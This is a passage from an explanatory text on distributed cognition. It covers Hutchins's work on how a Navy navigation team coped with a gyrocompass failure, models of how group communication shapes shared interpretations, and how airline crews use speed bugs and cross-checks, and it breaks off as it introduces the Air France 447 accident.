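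Overlapping knowledge requires the ship to train people in more jobs than they are doing at any one time. The Navy's system of promotion reduces this burden, since future plotters do useful work while they learn to take bearings. An organisation that taught everyone every job in a classroom would have to spend more on training to get the same overlap. When everyone can see and hear everything, a conversation that allows one person to catch a mistake may also distract another who is reading a scale.

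Another trade-off is between preventing errors and learning from them. UC San Diego's guide includes a question for students about why some errors might be better than none. A team that never made mistakes would get no practice in correcting them, and its beginners would miss lessons that fit exactly what they don't yet know. This is a reason to let novices try the work while others can still catch their errors, but not to welcome mistakes for their own sake, because each one takes time and attention, and the team may have little of either near a shoal. Seifert and Hutchins knew of no way to quantify these trade-offs, so they could not say how many errors a ship should tolerate for training.

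## How does the way a crew is organised change what it can work out?

A navigation team's checks depend on a particular division of labour, and Hutchins happened to be filming on the *Palau*'s bridge when that arrangement broke down. The ship was entering a narrow channel when its main gyrocompass failed, and the navigators had to find another way to plot their position while they kept taking bearings. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) argues that the team arrived at a good division of labour before any of them could have described one. He also used a computer simulation to study how the pattern of communication within a group affects the conclusions it reaches.

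### The calculation that replaced the gyrocompass

When the gyrocompass works, a bearing taker can read a landmark's true bearing directly from the scale. After it failed, the sights gave only *relative bearings*, angles measured clockwise from the ship's bow. To plot a landmark, the team also needed the ship's heading, which it had to get from the magnetic compass.

A magnetic compass has two errors. *Variation* is the difference between true north and the direction of the earth's magnetic field in the area. *Deviation* comes from the magnetic surroundings of the compass, including the ship itself. It changes as the ship turns, so a card near the compass lists the deviation for different headings. In *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight* (2010), Hutchins gives the full calculation:

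true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing

A westerly error counts as negative, and if the total is 360 or more, the navigator subtracts 360. For example, a compass heading of 318, a deviation of 2, a variation of 14 and a relative bearing of 47 add up to 381, so the true bearing is 021.

Each bearing takes three additions, so a fix with three bearings takes nine. But the first three numbers add up to the ship's true heading, which is the same for every landmark. If somebody adds 318, 2 and 14 once to get 334, the team can add each relative bearing to that. This takes two additions for the heading and one for each bearing, or five in all. It also gives the team a natural way to split the job, with one person keeping the heading up to date while another adds the relative bearings.

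But in the shorter method, a mistake in the heading makes all three lines wrong by the same angle, whereas a mistake in one of the longer method's nine additions makes only one line wrong and enlarges the triangle on the chart. The shorter method also assumes that the bow points the same way for all three readings, so if the ship swings two degrees between the first and the last, one of the lines will be off by two degrees.

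### Thirty-eight lines without the deviation

While plotting 38 lines of position, enough for nearly thirteen fixes, the crew tried several versions of the calculation, all of which left out the deviation.

The geometry helps explain how this could go on for so long. Leaving out the deviation has the same effect on the chart as a compass that reads a few degrees wrong. With the landmarks of the earlier example, leaving out a deviation of two degrees produces a triangle with sides of about 80 yards. That is not much larger than rounding can produce, so the plotter might not suspect the method. After a turn, the deviation might be five degrees, which would make the triangle two and a half times as large.

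On the *Palau*, the triangles did get bigger. The plotter swore about them to a colleague and said he was trying to work out which line was off. The team checked the lines and tested at least one possible source of error for each, without finding the cause. The plotter was assuming that one line was bad, but leaving out the deviation turns all three by the same angle, so if that was the only error, no single line was at fault.

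He then used the plotting tools on the chart to try changes that might improve the fix, and while doing so he realised that the deviation was missing. Trying small changes this way can reveal that turning every line in the same direction shrinks the triangle, which suggests that all three calculations share an error. Hutchins argues that handling the tools was part of how the plotter reached the idea, since nothing in the earlier calculations suggested that the crew was getting closer to it. He calls this analysis speculative. It follows from a hypothesis he describes in *Robust Embodied Navigation*, that navigation teams cope well with disturbances partly because of how navigators use their bodies.

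Once the crew included the deviation, it gradually became able to plot accurate positions again.

### Who did which part

The navigators had to work out how to share the calculation as well as which numbers to put in it. Hutchins describes a "rather chaotic search" among different ways of doing the sum and dividing it between people, followed by a stable arrangement. He thinks some of the changes were deliberate, but that the division of labour arose as each person dealt with their own immediate tasks.

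Suppose, for example, that the plotter does every addition at first and falls behind. The recorder has already written down the next relative bearing and is waiting, so he adds it to the heading the plotter has just said aloud. The plotter gets a finished bearing and stops doing that addition. Soon the plotter works out only the heading, once per fix, and the recorder does the remaining additions. Together they now do five additions instead of nine, though each was only trying to avoid a delay.

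In the symposium on the book, Bazerman remarks that the crew's improvised procedures quickly became regular. They can't have settled into their final form before the thirty-ninth line, because the crew was using the wrong sum until then. Correcting it would have required one more addition per fix from a team that already worked out the heading separately, and three more from a team that calculated each bearing from scratch.

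Hutchins concludes that "the organization itself" discovered the solution before any of the participants did. A recording can partly support this by showing that the crew worked in a new pattern before anyone described it aloud, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody had thought of it. A busy plotter might see the advantage of working out the heading once and start doing so without mentioning it. A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities by staging the same failure in a simulator, pausing it at intervals and asking each navigator who was doing what.

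Still, the incident is a good counterexample to the idea that people always organise work by planning it first. It can't show how often groups manage without a plan, or how often they settle on something worse. In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, Dekker (2003) describes a double bind in which people who follow procedures can fail to adapt when they need to, or adapt in a way that doesn't work. For 38 lines, the *Palau*'s crew had adapted but still had the wrong sum. If the channel had been narrower or the deviation larger, the same behaviour might have led to an accident.

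*Communities of Practice* (Huberman and Hogg, 1994) gives some theoretical support for the pattern Hutchins reports. It presents a mathematical model of a group that adapts to changes around it without central control. In the model, the existing pattern of collaboration becomes unstable, people try out new partners, and the group eventually performs better. This resembles a chaotic search followed by a stable arrangement, and shows that such a process can work in principle. Only the recordings can show whether it happened on the bridge.

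### How a group settles on an interpretation

The navigators who lost their compass agreed on the problem, but sometimes crew members start with different ideas about what is going on and have to decide together. At night, for example, the lights ahead might belong to a small boat going the same way or to a large ship coming closer.

Hutchins treats interpretation as a problem of finding hypotheses that fit together. *Interpretation formation as Constraint Satisfaction* (2020), a blog post that reproduces passages from *Cognition in the Wild*, gives his definitions. An interpretation is a set of hypotheses, such as "that is a large ship" and "it is coming towards us". Constraints are the relations between hypotheses, which can support or exclude one another. Evidence makes particular hypotheses more or less likely. A good interpretation is consistent with itself and with the evidence.

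A consistent interpretation can be hard to give up even when it is wrong. In *Collective Cognition*, Smart, Huynh and colleagues give the example of a military planner who believes in detailed plans and plenty of feedback but not in speed. The opposite beliefs would be just as consistent, but the planner would have to change all three to reach them, and changing only one would make the set less consistent. The tendency to keep an existing view and discount evidence against it is called *confirmation bias*.

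In Hutchins's simulation, each member of a group is a small network of linked hypotheses, which raise or lower one another's activity until the network settles. According to *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), the constraints among its hypotheses, its access to evidence and its starting state determine where an isolated network ends up. On a ship, these might correspond to a person's training, what they can see from where they stand, and what they expected before they looked.

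Hutchins then connected the networks. Duncan and Tweney, in *A Framework for Modeling Representational Change in Scientific Communities*, explain that the pattern of connections represents who talks to whom, and the strength of those connections represents how persuasive people are to one another. When Hutchins made the members more persuasive, they moved faster towards one of the two interpretations, but not all to the same one. Once they had reached an interpretation, they responded little to further evidence. If they communicated intensively from the beginning, they could all quickly adopt whichever interpretation was closest to their average starting view, regardless of which one the evidence favoured.

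Hutchins asks whether communication in a real group could ever be rich enough to cause this, and answers "Perhaps". In the one human study he cites here, Buckhout (1982) asked groups of witnesses to agree on a description of a suspect. Their joint descriptions were more complete than the individual ones but contained significantly more wrong details, many of them stereotyped. This is evidence that discussion can add errors, but it doesn't show that the groups became less willing to change their minds.

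### A model with three members

A much simpler model, constructed here for illustration and not Hutchins's own, produces the same effect. Each of three people has a single number for their opinion, between −1 and +1, and positive is right. In each round, everyone's opinion *x* changes at the same moment to

tanh(1.5*x* + 0.2 + *w* × the sum of the other two opinions)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and +1. The 1.5 makes an opinion reinforce itself, the 0.2 represents evidence for the right answer, and *w* is the strength of communication. The three people start at +0.5, −0.2 and −0.6, so two lean towards the wrong answer.

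If *w* is 0, nobody hears anyone else. The first person becomes more confident and settles at +0.92. The second starts only slightly wrong, and the evidence gradually moves them to +0.92 as well. The third starts too far away for such weak evidence to correct them and stays wrong, at −0.65.

If *w* is 1, the opinions after one round are +0.15, −0.20 and −0.38. The first person has lost most of their confidence because the other two outweighed the evidence. After two rounds, all three opinions are negative, and they end up close to −1. Even the second person, who would have found the right answer alone, ends up with the wrong one.

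The group is also much harder to correct. The third person, working alone, would change sides if the evidence rose from 0.2 to 0.25. With *w* at 1, the evidence would have to rise above 1.7 to make the group change sides, because two others now support each person's opinion.

The result depends heavily on the starting opinions. If the second person starts at +0.2 instead of −0.2 and nothing else changes, strong communication brings all three to the right answer, while working alone still leaves the third person wrong. Strong communication makes the group's first impression count for more and the evidence for less, which helps when the first impression is good.

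### Hierarchy, consensus and voting

Groups that have to act need some way of settling their differences, such as putting somebody in charge. In *Communications' Role in Hierarchy* (2020), Hutchins distinguishes an authority who receives the others' views from one who doesn't. When the authority's network receives input from all the others, and they receive none from one another, it follows the overall weight of their opinions and can change as those opinions change. Without that input, the decision is the same as if the authority had worked alone, even if the others explore many possibilities.

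An organisation can end up with the second kind of hierarchy by accident. Hutchins refers to a ship collision in which someone had interpreted the situation correctly, but the interpretation never reached the person with the authority to act on it. A junior sailor who hesitates to question a senior one could have the same effect.

A group can also talk until everyone agrees. *Cognition in the Wild* compares this to Quaker meetings, which decide without a vote. According to the passages reproduced in *Quaker Decision Rule* (2020), the outcome depends heavily on when members communicate. If they first look at different parts of the evidence on their own, more of them will on average find support for the best interpretation than for any other, and the group will move towards it once they communicate. But if some members have already formed firm and conflicting interpretations, they may never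 agree. Showing stubborn members evidence against their view sometimes helps, but it can also leave them with no coherent interpretation.

Voting avoids the deadlock, but it can give a different result from further discussion. Hutchins notes in *Demographics of Conceptual Space* (2020) that people often assume a vote gives the same result sooner. In the three-person model, if the opinions are +0.9, −0.2 and −0.2, a vote goes two to one for the wrong answer, but a discussion with *w* at 1 brings everyone to the right one, because the first person's confidence outweighs the others' mild doubts. A vote ignores how strongly people hold their views, which is a disadvantage here but would be an advantage if the most confident person were wrong.

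With the original starting opinions, and *w* at 1 wherever people communicate, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Result |
|---|---|
| Everyone talks from the start | All three wrong |
| One round alone, then everyone talks | All three right |
| The third person decides without hearing the others | Wrong |
| The third person decides after hearing the others, who work alone | Right |
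| A vote before anyone considers the evidence | Wrong, two to one |
| A vote after everyone has worked alone | Right, two to one |

In this example, a single round of independent work is enough to change the outcome. The first person becomes more confident and the second moves halfway to neutral, so their average opinion is just above zero when they start to talk.

### Diversity and agreement

Hutchins sees a trade-off between exploring different interpretations and committing to one. If many people have the power to decide what is going on, the group is likely to consider more possibilities but may never reach a decision. Concentrating that power at the top lets the group decide quickly but makes it more likely to ignore evidence that it has decided wrongly. Since most organisations have some way to end disagreement, Hutchins suggests that constant indecision may often do more harm than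 an occasional mistake. This is plausible for a ship approaching a shoal, but the existence of hierarchies is weak evidence for it, because people also create and keep them for other reasons, such as holding on to power.

Groups can get some of the benefits of both working separately and conferring if members first work alone, so that their individual biases don't all point the same way, and then compare results and choose. The second team that plotted by radar on some Navy ships was a useful check because it had different evidence and didn't copy the bridge's answer. Two plotters who discussed each line as they drew it might agree more often, but their agreement would be weaker evidence that the plotted position was correct.

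In the simulation, members easily reach different interpretations if they differ in their constraints, evidence or starting state and do not communicate too much. This is harder in a navigation team, because its members have trained together and held the same jobs. In the compass failure, the whole team left the deviation out of its sum, and more discussion of the individual lines might not have revealed the omission.

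### What later work adds

Shalizi, in *Naval Collective Intelligence*, a harsh review of the book, writes that Hutchins's simulation models "really do nothing for the argument". He has a point, because Hutchins did not fit them to any real crew, so their behaviour is not evidence about what happened on the *Palau*. Duncan and Tweney, who wanted to build on the models, also found them relatively abstract. But the simulation does show that, contrary to a common assumption, a group won't always do better if its members communicate more, even when every member is trying to make sense of the evidence. Zollman (2025) points out that researchers can also remove confirmation bias from such models and see what changes, which they can't do with people in an experiment.

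Later simulations support part of Hutchins's result. Glinton and colleagues (2010, reviewed by Smart and colleagues) simulated large networks of agents trying to establish whether a single fact was true. A few agents had sensors that were sometimes wrong, and the rest relied on their neighbours. An agent adopted a belief when its confidence passed a threshold, then told its neighbours. The researchers varied how much weight agents gave one another's reports.

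Suppose an agent starts out 50 percent confident in a belief and the threshold for adopting it is 80 percent. It needs seven independent messages in agreement if it expects its neighbours to be right 55 percent of the time, but only one if it expects them to be right 85 percent of the time. In the simulations, beliefs hardly spread when agents trusted their neighbours too little, and one neighbour could change an agent's mind when trust was too high. In between, most changes stayed local, but occasionally one sensor reading set off a change across the whole network. This happened when many agents were already close to the threshold, since a single message from a barely trusted neighbour can move an agent from 79 percent to 82.

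Greater credibility led to larger cascades in every type of network that Glinton and colleagues tried, though the effect was weaker in hierarchical ones. That fits Hutchins's view that organisation and persuasiveness both matter. But the size of a cascade measures how many agents change their minds together, and they may all be changing to the right answer. These results therefore confirm that strong influence can make a group's members change their minds suddenly, but are weaker evidence of how often the group will be wrong.

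Members of a group can also differ in how influential and how quick they are. In a follow-up that Smart and colleagues describe, the researchers added agents meant to represent humans, which the other agents trusted more but which updated their beliefs less often. A few of these agents helped beliefs to spread, but a larger number slowed the spread because the others were waiting for them. A bridge team with one respected navigator might benefit in the same way, but a team in which every report had to wait for a senior officer's opinion could fail to keep up with the ship's movements.

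*Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) describes research on how the structure of communication in a group affects the quality of the solutions it finds. Recent applications have mostly been in organisations that want faster scientific discovery or more creative teams. People in those groups can often work apart for weeks before they compare ideas, while a navigation team near land has about three minutes until the next fix.

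## How does a cockpit remember its speeds?

A navigation team near land needs a new position every few minutes, but an airline crew can do some of its work for landing well in advance and keep the results on the instrument panel. In 1995, Hutchins analyzed an example from the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized jet with two pilots. As the aircraft slows down to land, the crew has to change the shape of the wings at several specific speeds. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so they differ from flight to flight, and the crew needs them when it is busy with other tasks.

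### Why the speeds matter

A wing shaped for fast flight doesn't give enough lift at low speed. Airliners therefore have slats on the front edge of the wing and flaps on the back edge, which the crew extends to enlarge the wing and increase its lift. If the aircraft flies too slowly for its current slat and flap setting, the wing stalls: it abruptly loses lift and the aircraft drops, which is very dangerous near the ground. Each setting has a *minimum manoeuvring speed*, which leaves a reasonable margin above the stall.

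Extending slats and flaps early, while the aircraft is still fast, puts heavy loads on them, so one airline's manual tells pilots to wait until they are near the minimum speed for the setting they are leaving. The crew therefore has to match each change to the speed fairly precisely.

The landing speed, which pilots call the reference speed or Vref, is a compromise. A faster aircraft responds better to the controls and has enough energy to climb away if the pilots abandon the landing, but a slower one needs less runway and braking and would do less damage in a crash.

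### From the weight to the dial

At any moment, one pilot flies the aircraft while the other handles the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. Soon after the descent begins, the pilot who isn't flying looks up the speeds. In Hutchins's example, a display on the fuel panel shows a weight of 121,600 pounds. The pilot takes out a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 pounds, and opens it at the card for 122,000. It lists eight speeds for different settings of the slats and flaps. The pilot does no arithmetic, because the speeds for that weight are already printed on the card.

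The pilot then posts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The pilot flying repeats them, and each pilot slides four *speed bugs*, movable markers on the rim of the airspeed dial, to the right places:

| Bug, in knots | What the speed is | What the crew does as the needle approaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 227 | The minimum with slats and flaps retracted | Extends the slats |
| 177 | The minimum with only the slats extended | Extends the flaps to 11 or 15 degrees |
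| 152 | The minimum with the flaps at 15 degrees | Extends the flaps to 28 or 40 degrees |
| 128 | The landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees | Lets the aircraft get no slower |

When the needle nears 227, for example, the pilot flying calls for "flaps 0", a setting that extends the slats but not the flaps. The other pilot moves a handle to the matching label. Splitting the task lets the pilot flying keep both hands on the controls, which helps because the nose tends to rise or fall as the flaps extend. It also lets the other pilot check the speed before moving the handle. Hutchins thinks airlines probably adopted the procedure for the first reason and got the extra check as a side effect.

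The pilots formally check the bugs later, on the final approach. Each pilot compares the bugs on both dials with each other and with the card, and confirms aloud that they agree. At 500 feet, the pilot who isn't flying calls out the height, the difference from the intended speed and the rate of descent. "Five hundred feet, plus four, seven down" means the aircraft is four knots fast and descending at 700 feet a minute.

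### Which mistakes the checks can catch

Hutchins cites earlier research suggesting that the most common mistake in reading the speeds is probably swapping two digits. With the flaps at 28 degrees, the card gives a landing speed of 132 knots. A pilot who sets 123 instead has a bug nine knots too low, in a position that doesn't look odd. But the bug doesn't match the card or the other pilot's dial. If the pilot also said the wrong number when repeating the speeds, the other pilot could have heard the mistake.

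Opening the booklet at the wrong card is harder to catch. A wing's stall speed rises with the square root of the aircraft's weight, which gives a rough estimate of the wrong card's effect. A card 2,000 pounds too light lowers the landing speed by only about one knot, but a pilot who misread one digit and chose 102,000 pounds instead of 122,000 would get a landing speed of about 117 knots instead of 128. Both pilots would then set the same wrong speeds, and the dials, the spoken numbers and the card would all agree. Comparing one dial with the other would not reveal this common-cause error.

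The crew still has a good chance of noticing, because the weight is printed on the card and pilots normally post the card only a few inches below the weight display. If the display were wrong, a pilot might feel that 117 knots was low for such a full aircraft. Hutchins mentions that pilots compare the speeds with the ones they remember as typical, but he doesn't report how often this exposes a mistake.

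### Four ways of keeping a speed

By the time the bugs are in place, the cockpit holds the same speeds in several media. They differ in ways that affect what each is good for:

| Medium | How long it lasts | Who can use it | What can disturb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed card | The working life of the aircraft | Both pilots, once it is on display | Someone can misplace the booklet, but the operations manual has the same speeds |
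| Speech | Only while someone is speaking | Anyone listening, even while looking at something else | A moment's inattention |
| Speed bugs | Until someone moves them, normally for one approach | Each pilot, on either dial | Very little, unless someone touches them |
| Pilots' memories | Unknown | Only the person remembering, unless they speak | Interruptions and other tasks of the same kind |

Speech is the least durable of these, but it helps because pilots often have too much to look at and little to listen to. Reading the speeds aloud also tells the pilot flying that it is time to set the bugs. Besides the speeds, the card shows anyone who looks at it later which weight the crew chose.

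In many older cockpits, pilots look up the speeds in the manual and write them in grease pencil on a plastic card, or on any piece of paper to hand, such as a weather printout. An erasable card is easier to get wrong than a printed one because someone has to copy every number onto it.

Hutchins writes that because the bugs are so durable, pilots can calculate the speeds "arbitrarily far" ahead of their use. In practice, the aircraft gets lighter as it burns fuel, so a crew that set the bugs hours ahead would have to rely on a less accurate forecast of the landing weight. The crew therefore sets them about half an hour before landing, when the forecast is good and the pilots aren't yet busy.

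### From a sum to a glance

Bugs are markers on the rim of the speed dial that let a pilot see whether the needle has reached the next important speed, instead of having to remember that speed, read the current one and compare the two numbers. The bugs also divide the rim into regions, and pilots learn to see each region as belonging to a particular wing setting. They still have to remember which setting belongs to which region, because the dial doesn't label them.

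The pilots also found that they could use the shape of a marker to check their speed. Besides the four bugs on the rim, the dial has an orange one inside the instrument, the *salmon bug*, which shows the speed the crew has selected for the automatic systems. On the final approach, the pilot who isn't flying must speak up whenever the aircraft is more than five knots from its intended speed. The pilot can check this without subtracting, because the base of the salmon bug covers about ten knots of the scale. If the intended speed is 130 knots, the base stretches from about 125 to 135, and the speed is within the limit when the needle points at any part of it.

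The engineer who specified the airspeed indicator for the Boeing 757 and 767 told Hutchins that the specification gives no width for the base of the speed marker. The drawings show the base just fitting between the large marks on the scale, which are ten knots apart. To make the scale easier to read, the engineers wanted a marker that was easy to find but never hid more than one large mark. Pilots also came to use the marker as a measuring tool. A redesign that narrowed it could have ended that use without anyone at the factory realizing.

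To call "plus four" rather than the less exact "within five", a pilot needs more than a glance and has to judge how far the needle is from the centre of the bug. But once one pilot has said "five knots fast", the other can correct the speed without looking away from the path to the runway.

### Whose memory is it?

Donald Norman, who had worked with Hutchins on cockpit checklists, called speed bugs an excellent example of a memory aid. *Coffee Cups in the Cockpit* (Norman, 1992) recounts that some pilots used to carry grease pencils or tape to mark their dials, and that manufacturers later built markers into the instruments. Norman also wrote that the bugs let pilots check their speed at a glance instead of comparing numbers, so he and Hutchins largely agreed about how pilots use them.

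Hutchins objects to calling the speed bugs a "memory aid", as he did to the idea that a chart amplifies the mind. In his view, the bugs give the pilots a task that needs less memory, rather than improving their memory. He concludes that the bugs "are part of the process by which the cockpit system remembers speeds".

Setting a bug involves hearing a number, repeating it and finding it on a scale, which is a fairly good way to learn it. Hutchins accepts that this may leave a more lasting memory. Researchers could test this by covering the dials in a flight simulator and asking pilots for the speeds. If pilots who had set bugs remembered the speeds better than those who had only heard them, that would suggest the bugs improve the pilots' own memory, which would count against parts of this argument.

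Researchers could also test how much the crew depends on the bugs by secretly moving one of them on both dials. If the pilots then extended the flaps at the wrong speed, it would suggest that they relied mostly on the bugs, as Hutchins believes. If they still acted at the right speed, it would suggest that they relied on their own memories more than his account implies. Hutchins reports no experiment of either kind.

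Hutchins uses the word "memory" for what the whole cockpit does because the crew creates a representation, keeps it and later uses it to organise its actions. By that definition, the cockpit plainly remembers. Someone who reserves the word for minds could accept his whole description and still say that the two pilots marked their dials so that they wouldn't have to remember. No experiment could settle which use of the word is right.

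A single bug is easy to use, but some instruments had five or more, and Norman expected pilots to confuse them. He called this a "memory burden". Hutchins's analysis helps explain the concern, since pilots must know for themselves what each unlabelled bug means. Norman's claim was a prediction, though, and he didn't report any errors from such confusion.

### What happens when it goes wrong

Hutchins calls his description "somewhat stylized". He based it on an airline's manual, his own flights, interviews and simulator recordings. He left out extended examples from real flights because the technical detail would have overwhelmed most readers. The description therefore shows how the procedure normally works and includes no case of a crew getting its speeds wrong.

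Hutchins observed over 100 flights and never saw a crew forget to work out and set the speeds. This is good evidence that forgetting is uncommon, but it can't show how uncommon. If crews forgot on one flight in 34, an observer would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing no case in 100 flights. The pilots may also have been more careful than usual with a researcher sitting behind them. Hutchins acknowledges that crews do sometimes miss these steps, occasionally with fatal results. He analyses none of those cases, so his paper can show that the cockpit offers many chances to catch an error, but not how often crews use them.

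In the doctoral thesis *Analysis of joint cognitive systems* (2010), Eder Henriqson, a pilot like Hutchins, sorts the ways of getting take-off speeds wrong into 12 types. These speeds include the one at which the pilot raises the nose. The data came from a larger research programme between 2007 and 2010, which Henriqson, Saurin and Bergstrom (2010) describe in *A coordenação como um fenômeno cognitivo distribuído e situado em cockpits*. The programme drew on about 60 hours of interviews, observations of 64 simulated flights and 12 legs of real airline flights, as well as manuals and training courses.

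The thesis treats the pilots and their equipment as one system and finds four weaknesses in how that system produces take-off speeds. The pilots' and instruments' representations are always incomplete. Some steps require the crew to interpret information, so they can't be reduced to glancing at a needle. The pilots and equipment don't coordinate in one standard way. Finally, the measures for preventing failures are precise but inadequate. With the wrong speed card, for example, two pilots can compare their dials perfectly and still approve the same wrong number.

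This is an important correction to the tidy picture in the landing example, but it doesn't contradict Hutchins's explanation of how the bugs work. It also suggests that the procedure is likely to be weakest when the take-off runway changes late. Henriqson and colleagues note that the crew then has to reprogram the flight computer in a hurry. The crew loses the main advantage of preparing in advance and has to enter and check its figures under pressure.

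Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argue that both Hutchins and Henriqson's team left out the pilots' bodily habits. They recorded pilots thinking aloud and filmed them in simulators, then asked some of them to comment on the recordings. They also recorded the discussions that followed the pilots' twice-yearly simulator assessments. They found that much of flying consists of practised sequences in which one movement leads to the next, which they call "kinetic melodies". When a pilot flies more than one type of aircraft, something in one cockpit can set off a sequence that belongs to the other, even though the two cockpits are physically different. The pilot may then miss a speed, or an action that depends on it, despite knowing what the speed should be.

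Hutchins explains the crew's performance partly by a *schema*, a learned way of seeing the dial as a set of meaningful regions. Roth, Mavin and Munro object that if schemas were enough, an amateur golfer with the same schemas as Tiger Woods would move like him. The objection is fair in that knowing what the 177-knot bug means is different from reliably acting when the needle reaches it. It is weaker against the account of how crews look up speeds and set the bugs, because they do this slowly and with the numbers in front of them.

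Errors by pilots who switch between aircraft also bear on whose memory is at work. When a pilot follows a habit from another cockpit despite the instruments in this one, the pilot's own memory is guiding the action and the cockpit's reminders have failed. Such cases show that this can happen, but not how often, and pilots who fly several types are the most likely to have the problem.

Adriaensen, Patriarca and colleagues (2019), in *A socio-technical analysis of functional properties in a joint cognitive system*, extended this kind of analysis to the cockpit of a DC-9. They mapped how each function in the system depends on the others, which helps an analyst trace how a change in one step affects the rest. Hutchins had treated instruments as media that carry information between people, but Adriaensen and colleagues count instruments and artifacts as agents with functions of their own. This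 makes good sense for an autopilot, which acts by itself, but less for a plastic marker that stays where a pilot leaves it. Still, including the marker in the map makes it harder to overlook.

### When the dial became a tape

Many newer cockpits have a *tape* instead of the round dial. A tape is a vertical strip of numbers that scrolls past a pointer on a screen. It shows the current speed accurately, and pilots can easily see whether the aircraft is above or below a selected speed. A psychologist who saw the indicator only as a source of numbers would expect the two displays to work equally well.

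In 1999, Hutchins argued that the tapes of the time had lost some of what made the dial useful. A dial shows the whole range of speeds, and its needle points in a different direction when the aircraft is fast than when it is slow, which a pilot can notice out of the corner of an eye. A tape shows only the part of the range around the current speed and looks much the same at any speed, so the pilot has to look straight at it and think about the number. Norman had already complained that some early computer displays left out speed bugs.

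Many pilots told researchers that they were uncomfortable with tapes but found it hard to say why. Hutchins's analysis offers a plausible reason, and he mentions at least one fatal accident linked to loss of speed awareness with a digital tape. Pilots' complaints and this accident link are still fairly weak evidence that tapes are worse overall. A better test would let the speed drift in a simulator while pilots were busy with something else and measure how soon they noticed with each display.

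Boeing also developed a computer-drawn round dial that kept the advantages of the old instrument and labeled the speed bugs, so pilots no longer had to remember what each one meant. Hutchins designed a tape that always showed the whole range of safe speeds, with a box that moved up and down within it to mark the current speed. Pilots could judge the box's position without looking straight at it. NASA had the design running in a flight simulator, but Hutchins gives no results from pilots using it.

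Computers have also replaced the booklet in some cockpits, where the crew can look up approach speeds on a page of the flight management computer. The crew doesn't have to find the right card, but both pilots can easily see a card posted between them. Captains of automated aircraft complained that they had trouble supervising their first officers' use of the computer because each pilot's screen was hard to see from the other seat.

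## How do crew members keep track of one another, and what happens when they cannot?

A captain who can't see the first officer's screen needs another way to know what the first officer is doing. In older cockpits, pilots picked up much of this without asking, because they listened to the same radio and their controls moved together. In *Distributed cognition in an airline cockpit*, Hutchins and Tove Klausen (1996) traced how a crew did this during about ninety seconds of a simulated Boeing 727 flight. The captain, first officer and second officer had met that day. The second officer looks after the engines, fuel and other systems from a panel behind the other two pilots.

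### A missed frequency

An airliner crossing the country passes from one air traffic controller to the next, each using a different radio frequency. In one case, a controller told the crew to change to 132.8. The captain, who was handling the radio, missed the number and so did not repeat it or tune to it as required. The captain looked at the first officer, who supplied the frequency.

The controller said the number in a second or so, and the first officer remembered it. The captain's look prompted the first officer to say it aloud, so the captain knew it too. The captain then repeated the instruction to the controller, which is called a *read-back*, and set the frequency on the radio dial, so nobody had to remember it any longer.

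A read-back can expose a mistake in the frequency a pilot says, but not in the one the pilot then dials. If the captain had swapped two digits and said 123.8, the controller or the first officer could have objected. But if the captain had said 132.8 and then dialled 123.8, the controller would have heard a correct read-back. Only someone in the cockpit could have seen the wrong number on the dial. If nobody had noticed it, the crew would have found out when the next controller didn't answer.

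The first officer didn't need the frequency to fly the aircraft. If each pilot had listened only for what their own job required, the captain would have had to ask the controller to repeat the frequency, on a channel that other aircraft were also using.

The crew also received an instruction to "expedite your climb", meaning to climb faster than usual. One of them missed it and learned of it from a colleague. This sort of instruction is harder to keep track of than a frequency or an altitude because a pilot can't set it on a dial. Until someone increases the power or changes the angle of the climb, it exists only in people's heads. A pilot who has heard it will expect the engines and the altimeter to show a change, and can speak up if they don't. If the whole crew misses it, they will fly a normal climb and see nothing wrong, though the controller might notice that they didn't read the instruction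 back.

### Between people who had just met

The captain's look worked as a question because the two pilots had *intersubjective understanding*: they understood the situation in the same way, and each could count on the other to do so. The captain could assume that the first officer had heard the frequency, since both were listening to the same radio. The first officer knew that a captain in this position should read the frequency back at once. A captain who looked across instead of speaking therefore probably did not have it, though the same look a minute later might have meant something else.

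Aboard the *Palau*, a plotter could anticipate a bearing taker's difficulties after doing the same job for months or years. The three pilots had no such history together. But airlines train their crews in standard procedures, so a first officer knows roughly what any captain will do after a change of frequency, and notices when the captain doesn't do it. The pilots also sat close together, so much of one another's work was within their horizon of observation.

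Hutchins and Klausen had to infer what the captain meant by looking across. Their inference is a good one because the first officer's answer fitted the situation and the captain then used it. To find out how often colleagues miss or misread such looks, researchers would have to watch many crews and count the cases.

### Controls that don't move together

Hutchins and Klausen warned that newer cockpits could take away some of the information pilots use to keep track of each other. In a Boeing 727, a linkage joins the two control columns, so when one pilot pulls back, the other can see and feel their own column move too. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, each pilot has a small side-stick beside the outer armrest, and moving one does not move the other. The pilots also have separate computer panels, so neither can see the other's entries. They therefore have to tell each other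 more, and they are least likely to do that when they are busy.

Airbus chose side-sticks because they leave a clear view of the instruments and take up less room than columns, and it left out the linkage between them to save weight and moving parts. Even a linked side-stick would show the other pilot less than an older column does, because it sends the pilot's request to computers, which move the control surfaces and hold the flight path when the pilot lets go. For much of a normal flight, it would sit in the centre and show very little. Airbus relied on the rule that only one pilot flies at a time. If both move their sticks, the computers add the two movements together and warn the crew, and either pilot can press a button to take priority.

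Later manufacturers showed that the two pilots' side-sticks can be linked. The Gulfstream G500, a business jet that American regulators certified in 2018, links them electronically, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing. This design requires extra equipment but keeps the clear view of the instruments that side-sticks allow.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled at night and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, published its conclusions in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The accident is a hard test of Hutchins and Klausen's warning because one pilot held the nose up for most of the descent and his colleagues didn't stop him.

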